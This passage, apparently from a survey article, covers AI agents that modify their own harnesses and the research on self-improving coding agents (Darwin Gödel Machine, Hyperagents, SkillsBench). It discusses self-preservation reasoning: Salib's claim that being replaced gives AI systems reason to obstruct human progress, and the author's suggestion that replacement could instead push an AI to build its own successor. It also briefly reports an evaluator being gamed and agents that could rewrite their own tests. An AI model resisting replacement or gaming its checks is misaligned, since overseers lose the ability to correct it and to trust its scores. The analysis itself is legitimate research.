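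Another version chooses one action at a time and can fail to coordinate with itself. In an example from Demski and colleagues, an agent chooses a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks its other choice will be green with probability *q*, it expects $10q$ dollars from green and $5(1-q)$ dollars from red, so it picks red whenever *q* is below one third. Demski and colleagues must assume that such problems don't arise to prove that this version has no reason to modify itself.

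A frozen language model can face this problem in two separate sessions. A saved instruction to always choose green would solve it. An agent can therefore have a good reason to change its harness even when its goal stays the same.

### Would an AI refuse to improve itself?

Omohundro expects capable systems to improve themselves as long as they can protect their goals. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that they usually couldn't protect their goals, and so would have reason not to improve themselves. Like people, an AI that creates a more capable AI risks creating one whose goals differ from its own.

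Salib argues that an AI would have trouble passing its goal on to a successor, because what an AI learns to pursue can differ from what its training rewards. An AI rewarded for making paper clips might come to value bending metal. If it trains a successor with the same reward, the successor might find that casting paper clips is faster and come to value casting instead. Salib also cites an experiment in which an AI learned to open chests in an environment where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it kept collecting them although it had no use for them. The AI also can't easily copy its learned goals directly, because they are spread over billions of parameters.

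Whether an AI refrains from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: seeing this danger, improving itself, and passing its goals on to a successor. Salib thinks the first is the easiest and the last is the hardest. Most people can understand the danger, only a few can improve on the best AI, and nobody has worked out how to give an AI the goals they want. He therefore predicts that progress will pause at roughly human level, at least if the AI systems can influence it.

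*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes the opposite view. It argues that AIs that can improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with almost any goal. Both views may be right about different situations. In the example, the agent's future is worth 8 if it stays as it is. Suppose a successor would be worth 10 if it kept the agent's goal and nothing if it didn't. The agent should then build it only if the goal has more than an 80% chance of surviving. But if the agent's developers are about to replace it, and its future is worth only 1, a chance above 10% is enough. Salib mentions that people tend to stop running older models and treats this as a reason for AI systems to obstruct human progress, but it could equally be a reason for them to risk building their own successors.

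Another reply is that an AI could change itself a little at a time instead of building a separate successor. Salib, commenting as petersalib on the AI Alignment Forum, answered that this makes little difference, because an AI whose goals had changed would want to keep the new ones. This answer is convincing for changes to the weights, but not for most changes to a harness. An agent that saves a cleaning script keeps the same weights and can read the file before using it again. Salib regards faster hardware as a relatively low-risk improvement, and a small script seems even safer.

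### Which results apply to language models

The two-part action fits a language-model agent quite well. Since the model *f* is frozen, the second part of the action is the choice of the next harness:

$$a_t = (\check a_t, H_{t+1})$$

In the model of Everitt and colleagues, an agent can select only policies that have names. A harness can serve as the name of the policy that *f* follows when it runs with the harness's files, so the agent can reach only the policies that *f* can follow under some harness.

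One could also treat *f* alone as the agent. A saved note is then part of the world, and reading it is an observation. Everitt and colleagues define a policy as a rule applied to the whole history, so an agent that learns from experience still follows a single policy. On that view, a frozen model that reads its old notes hasn't modified itself. The mathematics works either way, so it doesn't settle whether to use the narrow or the wide sense of self-modification.

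The utility function is harder to match to something in a language model. Training rewards some outputs over others, but nobody knows of an explicit utility function in the resulting weights, and a language model doesn't calculate $Q^{\mathrm{re}}$ before it saves a file. The theorems about optimal agents therefore don't show that a language model will protect its goals. Hao and Ho's experiment with short dialogues about the meaning of "I" suggests that a model's resistance to being replaced depends heavily on training. Salib's argument has a similar gap, because it depends on an AI having goals stable enough to be worth protecting.

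The comparison between the three agents is more useful when it covers the whole system, including the evaluator, which is usually outside the agent. A system that runs the changed agent on a fixed set of tests, and keeps the change only if the score rises, works much like the realistic agent, because the new version's behaviour is measured against the old standard. The model doesn't have to foresee the effects of its own changes. If the agent can rewrite the tests as well as its tools, the system is closer to the hedonistic agent, and a test that always passes works like "always satisfied". An agent that saves a tool without anyone checking how it affects later tasks is like the ignorant agent.

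A fixed test is still much weaker than a proof. The cleaning script fails on 5% of folders, so it has a 36% chance ($0.95^{20}$) of passing a test on 20 folders. An evaluator outside the agent can also be wrong about what people want, and the agent may influence the score without changing the tests, as with the log of finished tasks.

The result about ignorant agents applies most easily to language models, because any agent that makes lasting changes to itself without predicting their effects can damage itself by accident, whether or not it has a utility function. The Gödel machine's guarantee doesn't apply, since language models don't prove that their edits are useful. For the same reason, the Löbian obstacle doesn't stop them from building successors. But the practical difficulty behind that obstacle remains, because nobody can check in advance everything a more capable successor will do.

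The prediction that an agent will resist correction applies only partly to language models. A frozen model can't stop people from editing its harness unless it has tools that let it interfere, and developers can limit those tools and set rules for self-modification.

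## Experiments in which coding agents rewrite their own code

Researchers let a coding agent edit its own harness and then count how many programming tasks the edited agent solves. This test replaces the proof of improvement that a Gödel machine requires, because nobody can prove that a new editing tool will help a language model.

Two systems from 2023 came close to being coding agents that rewrite their own code. Voyager, an agent that played Minecraft with a frozen GPT-4, wrote small programs for tasks in the game and saved the ones that worked for later use. The Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP) had a language model improve a program that improves other programs. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) point out in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* that STOP worked only on algorithmic puzzles and not on general software.

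### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started from a single, deliberately simple agent with a frozen model and two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. They scored it on the benchmarks SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real problems from open-source Python projects, and Polyglot, which has shorter exercises in several programming languages. The system keeps an archive of agents, which at first contains only this one.

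Each cycle begins with the choice of a parent from the archive. An agent's chance of becoming the parent is proportional to

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha - 0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1 + n}$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of tasks it solves and *n* is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has four such children gets a weight of $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$. One that solves 40% and has no children gets 0.27, so the system is almost three times as likely to choose the weaker agent.

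Next, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task that the parent failed, including the hidden tests. It proposes one improvement and writes it up as a GitHub issue, which programmers normally use to report bugs and request features. Its instructions rule out improvements that suit only one project.

The parent then works on this issue as it would on any other programming task, but it edits a copy of its own code. The edited copy is a new agent, and the parent stays in the archive unchanged.

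The new agent first attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench, an agent that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and is one of the best two in the archive gets another 140.

Finally, the system adds the new agent to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent on the benchmark. About half of the new agents passed this check in the SWE-bench run. The benchmark score instead affects how often an agent becomes a parent and which agent is chosen as the best at the end.

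An agent could change any of its own Python code, but not the model's weights, the benchmark, the rules for choosing parents and keeping agents, or the step in which o1 diagnoses failures.

### What 80 cycles changed

After 80 cycles, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. On Polyglot, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark.

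The gain on the full benchmark is smaller partly because the search picks the agent that scores best on those 50 tasks, and a top score usually includes some luck. On the other 175 of Polyglot's 225 tasks, the score still roughly doubled, from about 14% to about 29%.

The edits were ordinary software engineering. The new editing tool could show selected lines and replace a piece of text, so the agent no longer had to overwrite a whole file. The harness also gained code for making several attempts at a task and having a model pick the best one. Because that code stays in place, the same frozen model works differently in every later session. The benchmark measured this lasting change in behaviour directly.

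Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with one part removed or altered:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any edits | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

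The two main baselines are a version in which the first agent makes every edit and a version without an archive. When the first agent makes every edit, improved agents never use their better tools in the next round of editing. This version still gained 19 of the 30 percentage points on SWE-bench, so most of the progress didn't require agents to improve themselves, only an agent to edit them and a way to test them. The remaining 11 points are the evidence that improved agents are also better editors.

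Without the archive, a bad edit harmed every later agent, and the system barely improved. The best agent in the full run had ancestors that scored lower than their parents, and a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

The full SWE-bench run cost more than twice as much as either of the baselines, which cost about $10,000 each, so the extra spending might explain some of the gap on that benchmark. On Polyglot, three runs of the full system averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so luck probably doesn't explain the ten-point gap between it and the fixed editor.

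### The same harness with a different model

The most informative test for the question of whether the model changed "itself" came after the search was over. Zhang and colleagues took the best harness from each run and put a different model inside it:

| Harness and the model running it | First harness | Evolved harness |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench harness, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench harness, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
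| SWE-bench harness, o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot harness, o3-mini | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot harness, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot harness, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote all the edits to the SWE-bench harness, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained the most from them, improving by 40.5 points compared with 30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the notation $(f, H)$, the search changed the harness *H*, which also worked with a different model *f*. The improvement was therefore in code that anyone could copy and run with another company's model.

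The Polyglot run separates the model that writes the code from the model that uses it even more clearly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet again wrote the edits, but o3-mini did the test tasks. o3-mini's score more than doubled, while Claude gained only 1.3 points from a harness it had written. The search had favoured edits that helped o3-mini, regardless of which model wrote them. Since o1 diagnosed the failures, Claude wrote the code and o3-mini took the test, it is hard to say which model was changing itself.

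These experiments support the claim that the agent changed, because $(f, H)$ behaved differently after the edits and continued to do so. They don't support the claim that the model changed itself in the narrow sense.

Transfer alone doesn't show whether the model has changed, since a teacher who shares a new method with a colleague has still changed. But Xu, Dai and Zhang proposed withholding the notes as a test, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also fails it. When the first harness is restored, the model goes back to solving 20% of the tasks.

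How much the harness helps also depends on the model. The same files added 40.5 points for one model and 10 for another. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, found a similar difference between newer models. Their system lets an agent compare several records of its own work, or another agent's attempt at the same task, before it edits itself. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, this raised the score on 60 SWE-bench tasks from 68.3% to 78.3%. In the resulting harness, DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from 50.0% to 66.7% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 45.0% to 75.0%.

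In both studies, the model that gained most had started with a surprisingly low score. With the initial harnesses, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored slightly lower than its predecessor, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored lower than DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This suggests that the initial harnesses limited these models' performance, and that much of the improvement that transferred came from removing those limits.

*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) describes one such obstacle. The starting harness was a 49-line program that passed the full output of every command to the model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark for searching a large collection of documents, a broad search could print tens of millions of characters, more than the model could take in, and 65 tasks broke off. After the model edited its harness to shorten long outputs, it answered 57 of those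 65 tasks correctly, and its benchmark score rose from 34% to 90%. The search for a better harness had never used this benchmark.

On four other benchmarks that the search had not used, the average gain was only 1.58 points, which could easily be chance. Across all five, the evolved harness averaged 70.9, almost the same as the 71.2 of Codex, the harness OpenAI's engineers built for the same family of models. Xu's agent therefore went from a very basic start to roughly the level of existing human engineering. That is impressive, but large gains over a poor starting point support only limited conclusions.

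### Which agent does the editing

In an earlier method, Automated Design of Agentic Systems (ADAS), one agent designs another that does the tasks. The designer writes a new version of the task agent, checks its score and tries again, but the designer itself never changes. Zhang and colleagues modelled their fixed-editor baseline on ADAS. ADAS is a useful comparison because it produces rising scores, the most visible result of self-improvement, without any agent improving itself.

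Robeyns and colleagues removed the division between the two roles. In their Self-Improving Coding Agent, the best agent so far edits its own code to produce the next one. "Best" doesn't just mean the highest score on the tasks. For an agent that finishes within the time limit, the formula is

$$U = 0.5\,p + 0.25\Big(1 - \frac{c}{10}\Big) + 0.25\Big(1 - \frac{t}{300}\Big)$$

where *p* is the score, *c* is the cost per task in dollars, up to 10, and *t* is the time in seconds, up to 300. An agent that becomes a dollar cheaper per task gains 0.025, exactly as much as one that solves another 5% of the tasks. An edit can therefore count as an improvement even if the agent solves slightly fewer tasks.

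The agent's score on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks rose from 17% to a peak of 53% over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000 in total. The score reached 47% in round 9, fell to 27% in round 13 and jumped to 53% in round 14. Each task is worth two percentage points, so some of this movement is noise.

The same approach did little to improve the agent's answers to mathematics and science questions. The agent often passed these questions to o3-mini, which scored 87% and 79% on the two tests when it worked alone with high reasoning effort. The full agent averaged 76%. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some steps the agent had added to encourage careful reasoning interrupted a model that already reasoned well.

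### Gains on other tasks

An agent that improves on one benchmark may have become a better programmer, or it may have adapted to that benchmark. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) notes that repeated adaptation can raise a score without producing an improvement the agent can reuse. Researchers have to show that the better results come from the change the agent kept and not from repeated contact with the evaluator.

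The first evidence suggested that improvements made on one benchmark carried over to another. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's 14.2%, though no Polyglot tasks were used in its development. The agent developed on Polyglot showed a smaller gain on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% compared with the first agent's 20.0%. Zhang and colleagues also read the logs and edits and found no solutions hard-coded for particular tests, although the system did game its evaluator in a separate experiment on hallucination.

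A later rerun with a newer model was much less encouraging. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) ran the Darwin Gödel Machine and a later variant, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. They compared both with their own method, ELITE, which doesn't use edited agents' performance on tasks. The scores below are averages of three runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

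| | SWE-bench Pro, the 60 search tasks | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |

The Darwin Gödel Machine gained 26.7 points on the Pro tasks, which guided its search, and lost about a point on each of the other two benchmarks. Some of this difference must come from the Pro tasks offering more room for a better harness, because ELITE had no access to results on them and still gained 25.6 points, far more than on the other two benchmarks. The stronger sign of overfitting is that ELITE improved by 9.3 points on SWE-bench Verified, while the Darwin Gödel Machine didn't improve.

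In a single run with a second model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, the Darwin Gödel Machine gained 6 points on SWE-bench Verified and none on Polyglot. Liu, Liu and colleagues also report mixed results. On SWE-bench Pro, a harness that the Huxley-Gödel Machine had evolved on Polyglot scored 13.3%, slightly below the first harness's 16.7%, while the harness from their own system scored 26.7%. How well an edit carries over seems to depend a lot on how the system chooses its edits.

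All of these benchmarks also mainly measure whether a program passes its tests. An agent might become more careless with a user's files, like the agent with the cleaning script, and its score would not show it. The experiments establish that self-written code can change how well an agent programs, but they provide very little evidence about whether its other behaviour changes too.

### Editing without a score

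ELITE makes up to seven edited copies of the same parent agent, each with one improvement. The model then reads the code of all the copies, decides which improvements fit together and writes a new agent that combines them. In one case, it combined a change that let the agent read a command's complete output with a change that reported whether the command had failed. The system accepts the new agent if it runs and its basic functions work.

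This made the search much faster. ELITE ran no task attempts and took about 5 hours, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine ran 810 attempts over 43 hours. ELITE also worked with a stronger model and a harness that people already use. With Claude Opus 5.5 in mini-swe-agent, the score rose from 71.7% to 83.3% on the Pro tasks, and by 8 and 6 points on the two other benchmarks.

An agent can therefore sometimes judge a change to itself by reading the code, but the basic checks were essential. When Ren and colleagues removed them, the average score across the three benchmarks fell from 76.1% to 52.0%, below the first agent's 62.7%.

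An edit can also pass such checks without improving the system. Xu's system accepted any edit that stayed within certain limits and ran without crashing. GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model than GPT-5.6 Sol, added a rule that deleted older parts of long conversations. The rule sometimes deleted information that was still needed, so tasks took longer. Luna wrongly treated the extra steps as pointless repetition and, over the next three rounds, cut the conversation it kept from 480,000 characters to 48,000.

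In tasks that involved a user, the harness sometimes deleted the user's request, and the model kept inspecting its surroundings until time ran out. Luna's average score on tasks not used in the search fell from 46.5% to 37.2%. The theory predicts this kind of accident for an ignorant agent, which changes itself without foreseeing the effects. Comparing each version with the previous one on the same tasks would probably have revealed the problem.

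### Whether good programmers have good descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent which solves more programming tasks is also better at editing itself, because editing itself is a programming task. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested this by comparing agents' scores with the later success of their descendants. The score-based measures that earlier systems used to choose parents predicted that success only weakly, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.44 on a scale where 0 means no prediction and 1 means perfect prediction.

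Their alternative is to judge an agent by its whole clade, a biologist's term for an ancestor and all its descendants:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CMP}}(a) = \frac{\text{tasks passed by } a \text{ and its descendants}}{\text{tasks attempted by } a \text{ and its descendants}}$$

Suppose agent A solves 12 of 20 tasks (60%), and its two children solve 8 each. Agent B solves only 10 (50%), but its children solve 13 and 14. A's clade, meaning A and its descendants, has passed 28 of 60 tasks (47%), while B's has passed 37 (62%). The Huxley-Gödel Machine would therefore favour B as the next parent, despite A's higher score. It can also stop testing a new agent that fails its first few tasks and spend the time on an older one.

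This measure's correlation with later success was 0.78 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.63 on Polyglot. Wang and colleagues also proved that a system with perfect knowledge of what each clade will achieve could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that tests are repeatable and that searching for proofs uses no resources, so it covers a much simpler problem than the one Schmidhuber posed.

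The practical gain was modest. The best agent scored 56.7% on SWE-bench Verified, against 50% and 53.3% for two earlier systems. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that the test set had 60 tasks, so the best agent solved two to four more tasks than the earlier systems, though the search also used less than half as much computing time. The weak correlation is more important. If agents that code better are not reliably better at improving themselves, a rising benchmark score is poor evidence that the next improvement will be easier.

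### Improving the way an agent improves

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to improve self-editing directly. A hyperagent is a single program in which one part does the tasks and the other, the meta agent, edits the whole program, including itself. The agent can therefore rewrite the procedure that produces its next edits. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, that procedure was a fixed diagnostic step.

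On Polyglot, the score rose from 8.4% to 26.7%. The more interesting tests were in fields where doing the task well has little to do with editing code. In one, agents predicted whether a conference had accepted or rejected a research paper, and the score rose from 0 to 0.710. The first agent scored 0 only because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so a fairer comparison is the 0.630 scored by a reviewing agent that people designed. In another, agents wrote the reward function used to train a simulated four-legged robot, and the score rose from 0.060 to 0.372. When the first meta agent made all the edits, the scores reached only 0.0 on the paper test and 0.213 on the robot test.

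The researchers then moved the evolved hyperagents to a new field, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They froze the meta agent, let it produce 50 edited agents and measured how much the best of them improved on the starting agent:

| What they carried over | Improvement after 50 edits |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 |
| Only the part that does the tasks | 0.100 |
| Only the meta agent | 0.620 |
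| Both | 0.630 |

This is the best evidence in these experiments that an agent improved its ability to improve. The meta agent had never worked on grading, so it could not have brought a ready-made solution. It did bring tools it had written for its own later use, including a program for tracking scores across generations and a memory of what had worked and why. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so some of the 0.620 may again come from fixing the format, but the original meta agent usually failed to do even that in 50 attempts.

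For improvement to accelerate, such an advantage would have to keep growing. In a longer run of 200 edits, with the meta agent free to change itself again, hyperagents with earlier experience started ahead, but those without it had almost caught up by the end. The final scores were 0.640 and 0.610, and the difference was not statistically significant. *Hyperagents* therefore does not claim to have established self-accelerating improvement.

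Other systems also made their largest gains early. In the ELITE run that Ren and colleagues examined most closely, the first accepted edit raised the score from 60.0% to 81.7%, and the next four together added 5 points. None of these experiments shows each round of edits making the next one more productive over a long period. However, a benchmark can hide such acceleration, because an agent that already solves most of the tasks has little left to gain.

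The main experiments in *Hyperagents* also kept the evaluation and the choice of parents outside the agent's control. In early trials that let the agents rewrite the rule for choosing parents, their rules beat random choice but not the rule people had designed, according to The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving*.

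## Tests of whether self-written skills and tools help

Saving one skill is a much smaller change than rewriting the whole harness, and it is easier to test. Researchers run the same agent on the same tasks with the skill and without it. *Evolving to Match Capabilities* (2026) writes the gain for a model *m* on a task *T* as

$$\Delta_m(T) = s_m(T, S) - s_m(T, \emptyset)$$

where $s_m(T, S)$ is the model's score with the skill *S* and $s_m(T, \emptyset)$ is its score with no skill. Since nothing else changes, the difference measures the effect of the skill, apart from the usual variation between runs. Some studies add a third condition, in which the agent writes *S* itself. If human-written skills help and self-written ones don't, the problem lies in the agent's writing and not in skills as such.

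### Skills written just before the task

*SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared all three conditions on 87 tasks, each graded pass or fail by a test program. The human-written skills often supplied a detail that the agents lacked. One task was to find which river stations were at risk of flooding. The skill named the standard statistical method for this, and the average pass rate rose from 1.9% to 68.5%.

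In the self-written condition, the agent first read the task and wrote skills for it, but was told not to solve it. A fresh session of the same agent then attempted the task with only those skills to help.

| Agent | No skills | Self-written skills | Human-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
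| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The agents scored 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points lower with self-written skills than with no skills, while human-written skills raised their scores by 18.2 to 24.8 points. The self-written results are missing 3 to 8 of the 261 runs per agent, but even if all the missing runs had succeeded, scores would have fallen by about 7 to 10 points.

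Li and colleagues read a small number of runs to find out why. In 10 of 12 runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened or mentioned its skills. On one task, Claude Code produced a correct 3D file while preparing a skill, but left it in a temporary folder because it had instructions not to solve the task. The run then ended before the agent finished writing the skill.

Another skill contained a guess written as a rule. The task was to calculate the mass of a scanned object, and the skill listed as a "critical gotcha" that the measurements were in millimetres. The second session had no way of knowing that this was a guess. It ran the skill's script without questioning the units, and its answer was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading as well, so the guess was more reasonable than it appears from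 the score.

The clearest success came from a skill that named the faulty components of one app and listed every element the test would check, so the skill would be of little use for any other app.

Unopened skills can explain why the scores didn't rise but not why they fell, because an agent that ignores its skills should do as well as one without any. The runs that Li and colleagues examined also had unusually extreme results, so they may not be typical. So the evidence that self-written skills didn't help is stronger than the explanation of why they did harm.

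The February 2026 version of *SkillsBench* reported a much smaller average loss of 1.3 points. Results across its five combinations of model and harness ranged from a gain of 1.4 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to a loss of 5.6 for GPT-5.2. In that version, the agent wrote its advice and then worked on the task with the advice still in context, whereas in the later version a new session had to find and open the files. The smaller figure is probably a better guide to the quality of the advice, because the larger one also includes the effect of passing it on through files. The models and some of the tasks also changed between versions, so it isn't possible to tell how much each difference contributed.

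Bek, Bok and Sun (2026), in *FinSkillBench*, also found that self-written skills had almost no effect, in their case on investment management tasks. Excluding one model that scored zero throughout, the average score on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.366 without skills, 0.371 with self-written skills and 0.528 with human-written ones. The agents had no trouble finding their own skills, which they loaded in 97.7% of runs. Agents with self-written skills also used about twice as many tokens as agents without skills.

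The comparison with human-written skills is partly unfair because those skills came with tested scripts for the calculations. They raised the score from 0.247 to 0.719 on a basic portfolio problem that needs heavy computation, but made no difference on reading standard figures out of company filings, which needs little.

In all of these tests, the agent wrote its skills after seeing the task and used them immediately on that same task. A skill used only once is little more than a plan. The tests did not measure whether the skills affected later tasks, which is what would make them a lasting change.

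*Skill Generation Pipelines for LLM Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of *SkillsBench* and introduces SkillGenBench, a benchmark that includes skills written before the task is known. Six models wrote skills from code repositories and long documents, using five methods. Another model, MiniMax-2.5, then attempted 187 tasks with them. This tests how well models write skills, though it isn't self-writing in the strict sense because a different model uses them.

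On the repository tasks, MiniMax-2.5 solved 13.8% within three tries without skills, and the averages for the five methods ranged from 10.8% to 14.4% with generated skills. On the document tasks, it solved 23.4% within three tries without skills, and the averages ranged from 21.4% to 25.0% with them. The margin of error for each combination of method and model is about 5 points, so most of these results are hard to distinguish from no effect. In a smaller comparison on repository tasks, skills written without knowledge of the task generally did worse than skills written for it, and some did worse than no skill.

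Useful skills for these tasks did exist, because Zhou and colleagues kept a task in the benchmark only if an agent could pass it with a reference skill. They had improved the reference skills through repeated feedback from test cases, but the skills in the experiment were written without such feedback.

### Skills drawn from successful work

An agent may write a better skill after doing a task than before it. In *MUSE-Autoskill* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents attempted 75 SkillsBench tasks without skills. When an attempt succeeded, the agent turned the record of it into a skill and tried the same task five more times with that skill. All the agents ran on GPT-5.5, including the one in the Claude Code harness, which normally runs Anthropic's models.

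| Harness | No skills | Self-written skills | Human-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE-Autoskill | 46.95% | 53.42% | 59.67% |
| Codex | 44.80% | 47.52% | 57.58% |
| Claude Code | 42.43% | 44.27% | 56.15% |

The MUSE-Autoskill agent wrote usable skills for only 47 of the 75 tasks, and the other 28 counted as failures. This rule did not lower its score, because it had also scored zero on those 28 tasks without skills. Its scores without skills, 46.95% on all 75 tasks and 74.92% on the 47, both equal 35.2 tasks. The whole gain therefore came from tasks that the agent could already solve some of the time. On these, its score rose from 74.9% to 85.2% with its own skills, compared with 81.2% with human-written skills.

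The MUSE-Autoskill skills also worked in a different harness, raising the score of an agent called Hermes from 37.24% to 51.90%. Skills from Codex gave Hermes no gain. Writing a skill used about 364,000 tokens, and each later attempt used about 80,000 fewer than an attempt without skills, so after about five uses a skill would have saved as many tokens as it took to write.

This design tests whether a skill carries over to later sessions, but it tests each skill only on the task it came from. *MUSE-Autoskill* acknowledges that this may overstate the gains. Even on its original task, one skill lowered the agent's success rate, from 80% without it to 20% with it. The skill recorded a method for tuning the controller of a simulated heating system. The method had worked in the original run, but the measurements varied in later runs, and it sometimes chose settings that failed the test.

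Checking that the original runs succeeded helps, but an agent can still fail some tasks with the skills that it passes without them. *Learning by Doing* (2026) describes a commercial system, Zep Agent Skills, that builds skills from a stronger model's runs after a test confirms that those runs succeeded. The skills raised the pass rate in all 26 comparisons. On one benchmark, each comparison had 73 to 94 tasks that the agent passed only with the skills, and 14 to 32 that it passed only without them.

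Self-written skills may add little because they mostly contain what the model would have done anyway. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026) describes a way to find the parts of an expert's skill that the model doesn't already know. The model writes ten skills on the same topic, and a judge checks which of the expert's points are missing from them. With a note to follow these missing points closely, every agent did better on SkillsBench, although the skill itself hadn't changed.

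But a skill can be useful without containing new facts. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) classified how skills affected agents' work. The skill kept the agent to a steady procedure in 65.7% of cases and supplied missing knowledge in only 4.5%. An agent can write down such a procedure for itself once it has found one that works, which fits the higher reliability in *MUSE-Autoskill*.

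### The gain from writing and the gain from using

A skill can fail because it was written badly or because the agent didn't use it well. Lin and colleagues separated these causes in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, the experiment behind the notation $(f, H)$. A writer model updated the harness after each batch of tasks. Each task was scored before the writer saw any record of it, so the experiment tests whether lessons from earlier tasks help with later ones.

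Let $\Delta(f, e)$ be the change in the score of an agent with model *f* when model *e* writes the updates. The two measures are

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{update}}(e) = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{f} \Delta(f, e), \qquad \Delta_{\mathrm{benefit}}(f) = \max_{e}\, \Delta(f, e)$$

The gain from writing, $\Delta_{\mathrm{update}}$, is the average improvement across three agents from one writer's updates. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, updates by Claude Opus 4.6 added 2.2 points for an agent running Opus, 2.8 for one running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 17.3 for one running Qwen3-235B, an average of 7.4. The gain from using, $\Delta_{\mathrm{benefit}}$, is the largest improvement an agent gets from any of three writers' updates.

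Four of the seven writers had these average gains, in percentage points:

| Writer | SWE-bench Verified | MCP-Atlas (use of outside tools) | SkillsBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.4 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.2 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.8 | 1.0 | 3.8 |

The best and worst of the seven writers differed by at most 3.1 points on any benchmark. Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, came close to Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified and did better on SkillsBench.

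The evidence that writers are equally good is strongest on SWE-bench Verified, where the gains were large and the differences between writers small. SkillsBench had only 86 tasks in this experiment, so Qwen3.5-9B's 1.5-point lead over Opus amounts to little more than one task. On MCP-Atlas, the gains differed between writers by up to 3 points, nearly as much as the biggest gain, and updates by Opus helped six times as much as those by Qwen3-235B. So a stronger writer may still have an advantage on some kinds of work.

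The job-log task from the same experiment, called flink-query, shows how a small model can write as useful a skill as a large one. The versions by Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-9B contained the same five steps:

1. Select the events that mark a job as submitted.
2. Select the events that mark a job as finished.
3. Count each submission separately.
4. Output the job's identifier with its count.
5. Group events into sessions, with a gap of ten minutes marking the end of a session.

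The two skills differed in how to program the sessions, but Opus could program them with either one. It only needed a reminder of the second step, which takes much less ability to write than the whole program. But the steps are so specific to this task that they provide little evidence of how well a skill carries over to other tasks.

Agents differed much more in what they gained from the updates. On SWE-bench Verified, the results were:

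| Agent's model | Score without updates | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6% | 4.4 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7% | 19.3 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2% | 15.8 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0% | 2.4 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 2.8 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2% | 2.6 points |

Mid-range models gained the most both here and on MCP-Atlas, where GPT-OSS-120B had the largest gain, at 7.0 points. The pattern on SkillsBench was less regular.

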